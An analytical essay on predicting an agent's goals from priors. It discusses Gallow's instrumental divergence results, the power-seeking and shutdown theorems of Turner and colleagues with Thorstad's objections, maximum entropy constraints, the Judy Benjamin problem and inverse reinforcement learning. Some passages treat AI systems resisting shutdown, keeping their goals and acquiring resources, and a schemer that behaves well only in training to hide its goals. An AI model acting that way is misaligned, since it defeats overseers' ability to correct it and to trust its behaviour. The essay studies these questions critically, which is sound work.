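Writers on AI safety have asked what one could predict about a highly intelligent system without knowing anything about its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a system would probably try to survive, keep its goals, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. The claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim by giving an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, randomly sampled desires and working out what she would do.

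A desire here is a function D that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, or "world" for short. Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if the observer's probabilities meet three conditions:

- She expects every world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well, to some degree μ.
- For each world, Sia's desires are as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
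- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells the observer nothing about how much she likes the others.

It follows that for any two acts A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A as B. She compares their expected utilities, and the difference between them is

Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she does A. The terms in square brackets sum to zero, so μ drops out. What remains is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each as likely to be above zero as below it by the same amount, and such a sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

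With three acts, equal chances in every pair don't guarantee equal chances overall. An act with a certain result is worth whatever Sia makes of that one world, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that could lead to many worlds is worth an average over them, and averages tend to lie closer to μ. If the desires are also normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has a standard deviation of

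σ √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The act with the widest spread is the most likely to rank first and also the most likely to rank last. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of ranking first. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain result and two that each depend on a fair coin, the certain act has a 36.6 per cent chance of ranking first and the other two have 31.7 per cent each.

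Gallow also finds that in a choice between n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts. This is because an act beats any one alternative half the time, and if it has beaten one, it is at least as likely to beat the next. An act with almost no spread comes close to this minimum, because it beats the alternatives only when they all fall below μ. The minimum shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows, and for eleven acts it is less than 0.1 per cent.

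These results assume that Sia may care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. Otherwise, an act with uncertain results might never be best, since another act could guarantee the best of those results.

### The biases Gallow finds

Besides the preference for acts that leave less to chance, Gallow finds two biases, both of which concern choices like the stranger's between walking on and stopping. One is towards acts that allow more choices later. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits with probability 2/3 when there are three prizes and 9/10 when there are ten.

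The other is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can choose between a and b with her present desires, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Changing her desires leads to one world, in which she has changed and gets a, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two worlds. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If how much she likes each world is drawn from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3.

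Gallow doesn't find that Sia, an agent with random desires, has a general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. Improving her own mind may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would then choose. A bias towards having more choices can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires will usually lead her to play.

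Some readers have objected that the result about pairs of acts doesn't tell us which first steps are likely when A and B are whole plans. The stranger has three plans (walk on, stop and help, stop and harm), and in any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but two of the three begin with stopping. Similarly, nearly all of Sia's best plans could begin with acquiring resources. Whether they do depends on how many outcomes resources would make possible and how predictable those outcomes are. Gallow knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over the decisions that Sia might face, so real decisions could show a bias even if there is no general one.

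### Counting rearrangements of a goal

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in 2021 with a set of theorems about power. David Thorstad sets them out and criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how much reward it can expect to collect from there if it acts optimally, averaged over the rewards it might have. After removing the reward of the present state and adjusting for the discount γ, this is

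Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s and R(s) is the reward of s itself.

Each policy produces a pattern of visits to later states, and these patterns can be used to compare the agent's options from different states. State s offers at least as many options as s′ if relabelling some states turns every pattern available from s′ into one available from s. In that case, s has at least as much power as s′ for most rewards. A second theorem covers two actions that lead into separate regions the agent can't reach in any other way. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger region tends to be optimal.

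The words "most" and "tends" have a special meaning here. One starts with any probability distribution over reward functions, reassigns the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting distributions favour each side. If the stranger's rewards are 5, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to ignoring, helping and harming. In four of them the 5 goes to helping or harming, so she stops. Any three different numbers give the same count, so the theorem looks independent of the prior.

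But suppose the observer has good evidence that 90 per cent of strangers want to walk on and that the rest divide equally between helping and harming. Moving the rewards around gives three versions of her prior, with the 90 per cent assigned to walking on, helping or harming. Two of the three favour stopping. The theorem is true of her prior, but she should still expect the stranger to walk on, because the other two versions describe beliefs she doesn't hold. She could turn the count into a probability only by treating the rearrangements as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

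Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown. In one of their environments, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states, or a shutdown state it can never leave. Shutdown allows only one pattern of visits, so most rearrangements favour a room. They infer that such agents would tend to resist being switched off, and conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

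### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad replies that an agent maximises the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else will shut itself down. If the 3 were swapped with the value of a state in one of the rooms, the agent would go there instead, but this doesn't directly show what the original agent will do. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for instance through slightly different training. That is a claim about how agents get their goals, which the theorem doesn't establish.

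Thorstad also challenges the count by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, so by the same theorem most rearrangements favour going there. Either designers can solve the problem by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

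Splitting "harm" into robbery and sabotage caused the same problem that now affects the list of states. If we divide walking on into ten trivially different versions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and give each an independent reward, the probability that the stranger walks on rises from 1/3 to 10/12, or 83 per cent, even if the stranger values all ten equally. So we need to know which differences the agent cares about before we count the options behind an action.

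Thorstad also objects that power in this technical sense need not threaten anyone, since even an agent that wants to save whales would want to be better able to reach its goal. He adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. These objections are about what follows from the theorems, so they would stand even if the prior were beyond dispute.

Dreamland doesn't refute a defender who has evidence that a system's options differ in ways the system would care about. Money, for example, buys things that people with different goals value very differently, so more of it is useful to most of them. The argument then rests on what is known about goals and money, and the theorem is only used to work out what follows.

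### Which predictions depend on the prior

Real goals are rarely independent across outcomes. Someone who would enjoy one kind of conversation with the observer would probably enjoy a similar one. Readers of Gallow's work have objected to his third condition for this reason. The stranger's choice shows how much these connections matter. In the rows that mention correlation or opposites, the rewards are normally distributed with equal means and spreads, and her reward for ignoring is independent of the other two.

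| What the observer assumes about the stranger's rewards | Chance that she stops |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 67% |
| Help and harm have a correlation of 0.9 | 55% |
| Help and harm are exact opposites | 75% |
| Ignoring is always halfway between help and harm | 100% |
| 90 per cent of strangers prefer to ignore her | 10% |

A high correlation would suit a stranger who mainly wants contact, or mainly wants to avoid it, and cares little what happens next. Opposite values would suit a stranger who likes or dislikes the observer. If the value of ignoring the observer is halfway between the other two, the stranger always prefers one of the extremes, just as someone who likes heat or cold never picks the middle setting on a thermostat.

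In every row but the last, the stranger is equally likely to prefer either outcome in any pair. Gallow's result about pairs therefore holds even under strong correlations, because it requires only that every pattern of likes and dislikes be as probable as its exact reverse. His floor of 25 per cent doesn't hold, because the stranger never chooses to ignore when that option is always halfway between the others. The bias towards acts that keep more choices open shrinks as those choices become more alike, and it can reverse if the observer knows that the agent has a favourite.

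The reversal requirement is a strong assumption. Under it, a stranger is as likely to be pleased by the observer's injury as by her recovery, and an AI system is as likely to want to do the task it was trained for as to want, equally strongly, not to do it. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random, but calls it a fair concern that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task.

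Some of these results need no prior. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, but this shows only that either choice is possible. The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold for any starting probabilities, but they only compare how many rearrangements of those probabilities favour each act. Estimating how likely an agent is to choose an act still requires someone to choose a prior.

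When a prediction looks wrong, the observer should find out which assumption produced it before she changes anything. If she knows that only one stranger in ten stops, the prior that gave 67 per cent leaves out something she knows. She could add that frequency as a constraint, but she might also have listed the outcomes badly or wrongly assumed that people who want to talk always do. A shy stranger may want to talk and still walk on, in which case the behaviour model is wrong and the prior over goals may be fine.

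## Choosing the constraints

Any testable fact about strangers, such as how many of them stop to talk, can constrain the prior, and most people know a few. But a constraint is only as reliable as the number in it, which often comes from a handful of cases, someone else's remark or a theory about where goals come from.

### From an average to a prior

Suppose the observer scores help as +1, ignoring as 0 and harm as −1, and requires the average score to be 0.2, because she thinks strangers lean slightly towards kindness. Many priors have this average, such as a 20 per cent chance of help and an 80 per cent chance of being ignored, or a 60 per cent chance of help and a 40 per cent chance of harm.

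To find the prior with the highest entropy, she can look at the small changes that the requirement still permits. If she takes a tiny amount ε of probability from help and the same amount from harm, and gives both to ignoring, the total is still one and the average is still 0.2. The entropy changes by about

ε (log p(help) + log p(harm) − 2 log p(ignore))

At the maximum this has to be zero, because otherwise either the change or its reverse would raise the entropy. So p(help) × p(harm) = p(ignore)², which means that each step up the scale, from harm to ignoring and from ignoring to help, multiplies the probability by the same factor. The probability is therefore exponential in f and has the form exp(λf)/Z, where e^λ is the factor for a step of one. Longer lists need other combinations of small transfers but lead to the same formula. Each further constraint adds a term to the exponent.

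An average of 0.2 makes the factor 1.356 and λ 0.305.

| Goal of the stranger | Score | Prior | Payoff from trusting | Prior × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | +1 | 0.438 | +10 | +4.38 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0.323 | +1 | +0.32 |
| Harm | −1 | 0.238 | −10 | −2.38 |
| Value estimate | | | | +2.32 |

Without the constraint, trust was worth only +0.33. The payoffs of help and harm are ten times their scores, so the required average score contributes exactly 2.0 to the new estimate. The rest comes from the chance of being ignored, which is the only quantity the constraint leaves open. Depending on that chance, the estimate can range from +2.0 to +2.8.

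The list of goals therefore matters much less with the constraint. Without it, splitting harm into robbery and sabotage lowered the value of trusting from +0.33 to −2.25. With it, the value is +2.25 whether harm or help is split in two. Either split raises the chance of harm from 24 to 27 per cent, but the chance of help has to rise by the same amount to keep the average at 0.2, so the two increases cancel.

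### Where the average came from

The observer might have got the figure of 0.2 from ten past encounters, in which four strangers helped her, four ignored her and two harmed her. In that case she knows how common each kind of stranger was, as well as the average. If she uses the shares in her record as probabilities, trust is worth +2.40. She could also use Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count before calculating the shares. Bayes' rule gives the same result if she starts by treating every possible mix of the three kinds of stranger as equally likely. The shares are then 5/13, 5/13 and 3/13, and trust is worth +1.92.

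The maximum entropy figure of +2.32 lies between these two, so the shortcut looks harmless. But very different records have the same average.

| Record of ten (help, ignore, harm) | Value from observed shares | Value from Laplace's rule | Value from the average alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 0 | +2.80 | +2.23 | +2.32 |
| 4, 4, 2 | +2.40 | +1.92 | +2.32 |
| 6, 0, 4 | +2.00 | +1.62 | +2.32 |

If the average is the only constraint, the chance of harm is 24 per cent in every row, even though nobody harmed her in the first record and four people did in the last.

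The average score also doesn't reflect the size of the sample. If she has met just one stranger, who helped her, the average is +1. The only prior with that average makes help certain, so trust would be worth +10. After the same encounter, Laplace's rule gives help a probability of one half and makes trust worth +2.75.

A constraint rule turns data into a constraint, and the usual one sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its average in the data. Uffink, in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory. He also points out that other rules lead to very different probabilities. The usual rule goes wrong for the stranger because an average of ten encounters is only a rough guide to the long-run average. Its standard error is about 0.24, and trust stops being worthwhile once the expected score falls below −0.03, which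 is only about one standard error below the average of 0.2. If the average came from 1,000 encounters, the standard error would be 0.024 and she could treat 0.2 as nearly exact.

The constraint therefore stays steady under new lists partly because it treats 0.2 as exact. With only ten cases, that precision is false, and the list still matters. If the observer lists the two harmful strangers separately, as a robber and a saboteur, the value of trusting under Laplace's rule falls from +1.92 to +1.07. If she instead divides the four helpers into two pairs, it rises to +2.50.

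*Generalized Maximum Entropy*, a 2005 NASA paper, describes three responses that Jaynes considered: ignore the problem, extend the method so that the constraint value is itself uncertain, or add further constraints on the variance. Jaynes dismissed the extension as ad hoc, but *Generalized Maximum Entropy* argues that the laws of probability require it and that the other two responses are untenable. For a single decision about trust, the extension may change little. If the observer's uncertainty about the average is centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.24, the estimate drops only from +2.32 to +2.31. The extension matters when she later meets an eleventh stranger, because she can revise the 0.2 only if she regards it as an estimate rather than an exact value.

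### Which averages count as information

The observer can compute many averages from her ten encounters besides the average score. She could average the squares of the scores, which amounts to counting the people who didn't ignore her. She could also score harm as −2, if she decides that it is twice as far from ignoring as help is. Each of these choices gives a different prior from the same ten encounters.

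| What she takes from the record of 4, 4, 2 | Average | Value of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | +2.32 |
| Score, with harm at −2 | 0 | +2.53 |
| Square of the score | 0.6 | +0.40 |
| Score and square of the score | 0.2 and 0.6 | +2.40 |

In *Entropic Inference*, a defence of maximum entropy, the physicist Caticha (2012) argues that most of the trouble with choosing constraints comes from treating four different states of knowledge alike. The states differ in whether the user knows that a quantity is relevant to the problem and whether she knows its expected value.

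| Type | Quantity known to be relevant? | Expected value known? | What Caticha recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Impose the constraint |
| B | Yes | No | Keep the exponential form and estimate λ |
| C | No | Yes | Impose the constraint, with no guarantee of good predictions |
| D | No | No | Ignore the quantity |

Even when the user knows both things, the predictions are reliable only if the constraints are complete, meaning they contain everything needed to answer the question. The expected energy of a gas is enough to predict its temperature but not the position of a particular molecule.

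Physicists usually know which quantity is relevant but not its value. Caticha points out that they never know the expected energy of a hot object. They know that thermal equilibrium makes energy the relevant quantity, so they derive the exponential family of distributions and then find λ with a thermometer. For strangers, nobody has identified a condition like thermal equilibrium that would make the average of help minus harm the relevant quantity, and the observer chose her scores because they were convenient.

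Caticha says that maximum entropy gives no answer if the observer has only the record, because she has no reason to constrain one average instead of another. He allows an exception when the question is about a particular quantity, because information about that quantity's average must then be relevant. The observer wants to know the payoff of trusting, so the average payoff in her record, +2.40, is relevant. But if she requires the prior to have that average, its expected payoff is just the +2.40 she already had.

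Suppose that she does have a reason to think the average score is the relevant quantity. Caticha would then have her use the record to estimate λ by Bayes' rule. The most probable value of λ satisfies

expected score = average score in the record + (1/n) × d log p(λ)/dλ

where n is the number of encounters and p(λ) is her prior for λ. The last term is the correction that the usual constraint rule omits. If her prior for λ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ten encounters with an average of 0.2 give an expected score of 0.174 and make trust worth +2.06. A hundred encounters with the same average give 0.197 and +2.29. Jaynes had made a similar calculation without the last term and concluded that users may always equate the two averages. Caticha calls this conclusion doubly wrong, because the quantity also has to be relevant.

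### Conflicts with conditioning

Even an exact average from a perfect source can cause trouble. In 1971 Friedman and Shimony showed that learning an average through maximum entropy can conflict with conditioning, which is the ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Let r be the average score. The maximum entropy chance of being ignored is then

p(ignore) = (√(4 − 3r²) − 1) / 3

The observer's chance of being ignored is 33 per cent when r is 0, 32 per cent when r is 0.2 and 27 per cent when r is 0.5, and the sign of r makes no difference. So learning the average, r, lowers this chance unless r is 0, in which case the chance stays the same.

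This violates Bayes' rule. An observer's present probability for something must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after learning more, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. If she could be sure that tomorrow's news would lower her probability, she should lower it today. If she thinks all values of r from −1 to 1 are equally likely, her later probabilities of being ignored average 24 per cent, but maximum entropy gives her 33 per cent now. The two agree only if she is already certain that r is zero, which would mean she knows the exact average for strangers despite knowing nothing about them. In the version of the paradox about heat, someone who knows nothing about a physical system must likewise be certain that it is infinitely hot.

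Caticha replies that the paradox assumes strangers' average score is relevant, which an observer who knows nothing about them doesn't know. She should therefore ignore it and keep equal thirds. She could just as easily have scored goals by effort, with 0 for ignoring her, 1 for snatching her bag and 2 for carrying it home. Averaging over the unknown mean of that score would lower the chance of harm instead of the chance of being ignored. If she did know that the average of help minus harm governs strangers' goals, a 24 per cent chance of being ignored would be right, because she would have started with that information.

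This explains why complete ignorance does not commit her to r = 0, but it doesn't help if she knows she will soon learn more. Suppose a friend promises to tell her the average score tomorrow. Today she knows neither its value nor whether it is relevant, so Caticha would have her keep equal thirds, then impose the value once she learns it. The probability she assigns to being ignored will almost certainly fall tomorrow, and she can work this out today.

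Other defenders try to remove the conflict by treating maximum entropy and Bayes' rule as parts of one method. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, derives both as special cases of maximising relative entropy. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) instead treats maximum entropy as ordinary Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high-entropy distributions. Here the observer conditions on the average as she would on any other fact. But she has to believe from the start that strangers' goals are probably evenly mixed, and being equally uncertain about three goals gives her no reason to believe that.

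### A conditional report

People often learn about only one of several possibilities, such as what a person would do if they were hostile. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) uses an example of this kind to show a strange effect of maximising entropy. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, gets lost during war games. Half of the terrain belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Before her radio goes dead, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area.

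To update, Judy uses her old probabilities as the reference measure and chooses the new ones that satisfy the constraint and have the highest relative entropy. The result is 0.351 for Red Headquarters, 0.117 for Red Second Company and 0.532 for Blue territory. The probability of Blue territory has risen from 0.5, although the officer said nothing about it. If he had said 7/8, it would have risen to 0.58, and as his figure approaches certainty, it approaches 2/3.

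The effect arises because the rule divides the probability according to how many equally likely areas each territory counts as. A split of 3/4 and 1/4 has an entropy of 0.56, the same as 1.75 equally likely areas. After the message, Red territory therefore counts as 1.75 areas, while Blue territory still counts as two. Any uneven split makes Red territory count as less than two.

The same thing happens with the stranger. Suppose the observer starts by assigning a probability of one third each to help, indifference and harm, and divides the probability of harm equally between robbery and sabotage. A friend then says that he doesn't know what the stranger wants, but that if she is hostile, she is probably a robber.

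| Friend's probability of robbery, if the stranger is hostile | Chance of harm | Value of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | +0.33 |
| 75% | 30% | +0.77 |
| 90% | 26% | +1.52 |
| 100% | 20% | +2.40 |

The friend has only said which kind of harm to expect, but the observer becomes more willing to trust, which can change her decision. If she starts with help, ignoring, robbery and sabotage equally likely, trust is worth −2.25 and she refuses. If the friend then puts the chance of robbery, given hostility, above about 98 per cent, the observer trusts.

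### What the report depends on

Van Fraassen added a defence of the rule, which he credited to Peter Williams. If the officer's figure is exactly 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that removes one of four equal possibilities and leaves Blue territory with two of the remaining three, so the probability that she is in Blue territory should be 2/3. If the answer should also vary smoothly with the officer's figure, it can't stay at 1/2 for every figure below 1. The same reasoning supports the last row of the table, in which the friend in effect rules out sabotage.

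In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) dispute the step from "if you are in Red territory, you are in Headquarters" to "you are not in Red Second Company". In their example, two friends, Sarah and Marian, plan to have drinks at a hotel and to sit inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will fill the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have their drinks there. Sarah rules out having drinks there in the rain, but she doesn't think rain is any less likely.

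For cases like this, Douven and Romeijn use Adams conditioning, in which the learner keeps the probability of the "if" part fixed and changes only how she divides it. Judy keeps Blue territory at 1/2 and gives the two Red areas 3/8 and 1/8. The observer keeps harm at 1/3, divides it into 1/4 for robbery and 1/12 for sabotage, and still values trust at +0.33. Adams conditioning also minimises a distance between the old and new probabilities, which is relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged. Wanting to change one's beliefs as little as possible is therefore not enough to single out the maximum entropy answer.

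Douven and Romeijn don't apply the rule to every conditional. In another of their examples, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector then tells her that if Henry was the robber, he was also the killer, which gives Kate good reason to think he wasn't the robber. McNamara (2024) notes that in a third example of theirs, the probability of the "if" part should rise. The same might be true for an observer who has already noticed that the stranger is carrying a first-aid kit, and then hears that if the stranger wants to help, she will be carrying one. Douven and Romeijn propose a more general rule in which the learner weights each possibility by how reluctant she is to change its probability. They concede that choosing the weights may be a matter of skill.

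Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, get the answer of 1/2 by ordinary conditioning. They treat the message as a fact about what the officer believes, and give Judy a uniform distribution over the probabilities he might assign to the four areas. Under that distribution, his probability for Red Headquarters given Red territory is independent of his probability for Blue territory. Judy trusts him and adopts the average of the beliefs he might hold, so her probability for Blue territory stays at 1/2 whatever conditional probability he announces. This holds even if he announces 1, because Grove and Halpern take that to mean only that his probability is within some arbitrarily small distance of 1.

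Grove and Halpern list several assumptions that the answer requires. One is that the officer would always have sent a message of this form, with whatever figure was correct. Another is the uniform distribution, which depends on the choice of scale, as the stranger's k does. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, calls this distribution extremely unrealistic. It makes the officer's probability for Blue territory over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, even though an officer with good evidence that Judy is in Red territory would have a probability in the second range.

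McCutcheon also rejects the maximum entropy answer, because Judy can predict the direction of the shift before she hears the figure. He argues that when someone who doesn't know the background learns that one possibility has been ruled out, the probabilities of the remaining ones should usually move closer together. When the officer's figure is 1, this puts the probability that Judy is in Blue territory between 1/2 and 2/3. He doesn't think an exact answer is likely to emerge.

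Maximum entropy still has defenders here. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports it, and *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (Vasudevan, 2020) tries to make sense of the odd shift. But how the friend arrived at his figure matters more to an observer who has to act on his remark. Suppose the friend says 3/4, and the observer started with probabilities of one third each for help, ignoring and harm.

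| How the friend reached 3/4 | Chance of harm | Value of trusting |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger has no tools, which is three times as likely if she is not a saboteur | 25% | +1.63 |
| Three-quarters of hostile people in the area are robbers | 33% | +0.33 |
| The stranger is eyeing people's bags, which is three times as likely if she is a robber | 50% | −2.25 |
| The observer doesn't ask and uses maximum entropy | 30% | +0.77 |

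The first three rows come from Bayes' rule, and the maximum entropy answer matches none of them. In all three, a hostile stranger intends robbery with probability 3/4, so the friend could truthfully say the same sentence each time. But the observer should trust the stranger in two of these cases and refuse in the other.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *Updating Probabilities* that an observer who is told that the truth lies in a set of possibilities can simply condition on that set only if the speaker was equally likely to say so under each possibility in it. Suppose an acquaintance knows what the stranger wants and agrees to rule out either help or ignoring, but refuses to comment on harm. The acquaintance says that the stranger doesn't intend to ignore the observer. If the observer only deletes "ignore" from her list, help and harm each have a probability of 1/2 and trust is worth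 0. But if the stranger wants to help, the acquaintance had to say this, whereas if the stranger wants to harm the observer, the acquaintance could have ruled out either help or ignoring. If the acquaintance would have chosen between them at random, help now has a probability of 2/3, harm stays at 1/3 and trust is worth +3.33.

Grünwald and Halpern compare two ways of handling information that arrives as a constraint: maximising relative entropy, and conditioning on everything, including what the speaker might have said instead. They show that in a class of simple problems the two agree only in essentially trivial cases. They report that Seidenfeld, strengthening Friedman and Shimony's result, had already shown that no description of Judy's problem that includes these alternatives makes conditioning give the maximum entropy answer. So if the observer can find out why the friend spoke, she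 should use that instead of imposing his figure as a constraint.

### Sources of constraints on goals

A record of past behaviour is the most obvious source of constraints. It is most reliable when it is long, when the process that produced the earlier strangers also produces the next one, and when the observer notices harm as readily as help. But she records what people did and has to infer what they wanted. Suppose one of the four helpers in her record of ten was a swindler who was winning her confidence. The true record is then three helpers, four who ignored her and three who meant harm. The average score falls from 0.2 to 0 and the value of trusting falls from +2.32 to +0.33, so one misread encounter removes the whole benefit of the constraint. Swindlers have a reason to fake a good record, and that reason grows stronger as people give records more weight.

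Knowledge about where goals come from can help when there is no record. Natural selection gives us good reason to expect animals to want food, safety and offspring, and to favour their kin, since animals with very different goals left fewer descendants. These expectations are most reliable when the animal still lives in conditions like those of its ancestors, and less useful for predicting what one person wants from another at a particular moment. Evolution also produces deception. Females of some fireflies in the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. A male that assigned probabilities from the signal's usual meaning would misjudge such a female, even if those probabilities were accurate on average for females of his own species.

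Training can constrain the goals of an animal or an AI system in a similar way, because trainers know which behaviour they rewarded. The constraint is useful to the extent that agents with different goals would have behaved differently in training. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits may want to please or may want biscuits, and the trainer needs sessions without biscuits to tell which. If every goal on the list would lead to the same training score, as might happen if a system knew it was in training and had reason to behave well, requiring the prior to have that average score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Carlsmith's schemer is an extreme example. Its good behaviour in training shows that it can behave well, which the observer might have assumed anyway.

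Costs can also serve as a constraint, because few agents spend heavily on something they hardly want. Suppose that ignoring the observer costs a stranger nothing, helping her costs 1 and harming her costs 3, and that strangers spend an average of 0.5 on people like her. The exponential formula then gives her a 63 per cent chance of being ignored, a 30 per cent chance of being helped and a 7 per cent chance of being harmed, and trust is worth +2.96. Costs are hard to fake when the observer can see what the stranger gave up and knows that the stranger could not get it back. A swindler who buys an expensive suit can wear it again for the next victim, so the suit is weak evidence of his intentions towards this one.

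The observer's decision can change the costs as well. For example, someone who has handed over her keys is easier to rob. If trust lowers the cost of harm from 3 to 1 and strangers' average cost stays at 0.5, the chance of harm rises from 7 to 25 per cent and the value of trust is only +0.50. An observer who measured the costs before trusting strangers would overestimate the value of trusting them almost sixfold.

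## Learning from behaviour, and when the prior stops mattering

A prior matters most before the observer has seen the stranger act. Each act she sees changes her probabilities, and she may come to agree with someone who started from a different prior. Whether and how quickly they agree depends on the behaviour model.

### Two observers and a run of kind acts

Suppose one observer gives help, ignoring and harm a probability of one third each. Another has listed robbery and sabotage separately, so she gives help and ignoring 1/4 each and harm 1/2. At first trust is worth +0.33 to the even-handed observer and −2.25 to the suspicious one, so they make different decisions. Both then watch the stranger do one kind thing after another, such as returning a dropped glove. As before, they think a kind act has a probability of 0.9 if the stranger wants to help, 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.3 if she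 means harm. If the acts are independent once the goal is fixed, then after n of them

odds of help against harm = prior odds × (0.9 / 0.3)ⁿ

The prior odds are 1 for one observer and 1/2 for the other. Five kind acts multiply both by 243, so the difference hardly matters after that. But if a harmful stranger hides her goal and is also kind with probability 0.9, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds never change.

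| Kind acts seen | Harm shows, even prior | Harm shows, suspicious prior | Harm hides, even prior | Harm hides, suspicious prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.33 | −2.25 | +0.33 | −2.25 |
| 1 | +3.82 | +1.75 | +0.22 | −2.66 |
| 2 | +6.48 | +5.28 | +0.13 | −2.93 |
| 5 | +9.47 | +9.40 | +0.03 | −3.26 |
| 10 | +9.97 | +9.97 | +0.00 | −3.33 |

The difference between the priors stops mattering after a single act if harmful agents show their goals in their behaviour, but it never stops mattering if they hide those goals by acting kindly. Continued kindness even makes the suspicious observer more suspicious, because kind acts are evidence against indifference but not against hidden harm, which she thinks is twice as likely as help.

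Between these extremes, the time to reach agreement varies widely. The suspicious observer needs six kind acts before she will trust if harmful strangers are kind with probability 0.8, and 63 if that probability is 0.89.

Watching more public acts is therefore a poor way to expose a swindler, but watching what a stranger does when she thinks she is unobserved can work. Suppose that after five kind acts in public, the stranger, thinking nobody is looking, finds the suspicious observer's purse and returns it. If a harmful stranger would do that with probability 0.3, and the other probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.5, this act raises the value of trust from −3.26 to +1.98.

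### Deriving a behaviour model from maximum entropy

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, estimates probabilities like the observers' 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 from data. It describes each path an agent could take by a few features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a drive across a city. It assumes that the agent's reward for a path is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ.

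The next step is to average the features over the paths the agent actually took, and to require the model's paths to have the same averages. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, any model that matches the averages earns the same average reward as the agent, whatever the true weights are. Usually many distributions over paths match, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which has the same exponential form as before:

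P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of features, and θ · f(path) is their weighted sum. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them repeatedly. If the model's paths average fewer motorway miles than the agent's, the computer raises the weight on motorway miles, and it stops when the averages agree. These weights also maximise the probability of the observed paths under this formula.

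Suppose the observer meets a single stranger many times and scores each meeting +1 for help, 0 for being ignored and −1 for harm. If the scores average 0.2, the method gives a weight of 0.305 and probabilities of 44, 32 and 24 per cent. An average of 0.2 gave the same figures when it constrained a prior over strangers' goals, so the two cases are easy to confuse. In that prior, 24 per cent was the chance that an unfamiliar stranger wanted to do harm, but here it is the chance that a stranger with one known goal, a mild liking for kindness, does harm on a given occasion.

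With the prior over goals and the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, one kind act by the stranger raises the chance that she wants to help from 44 to 63 per cent. With the behaviour model, the chance that she helps next time stays at 44 per cent, because that model already treats her goal as known.

A prior over goals can still enter indirectly. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the averages adds a penalty on large weights to the calculation. Mathematically, this penalty is a prior that favours weak preferences.

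They tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described roads and turns by 22 features, learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, 78.8 per cent of the predicted route's distance matched the driver's. The best rival method matched 77.7 per cent, and predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent. Learning drivers' preferences thus accounted for most of the gain over the fastest route, and the entropy model added about one point.

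### Chance, and how reliable the agent is

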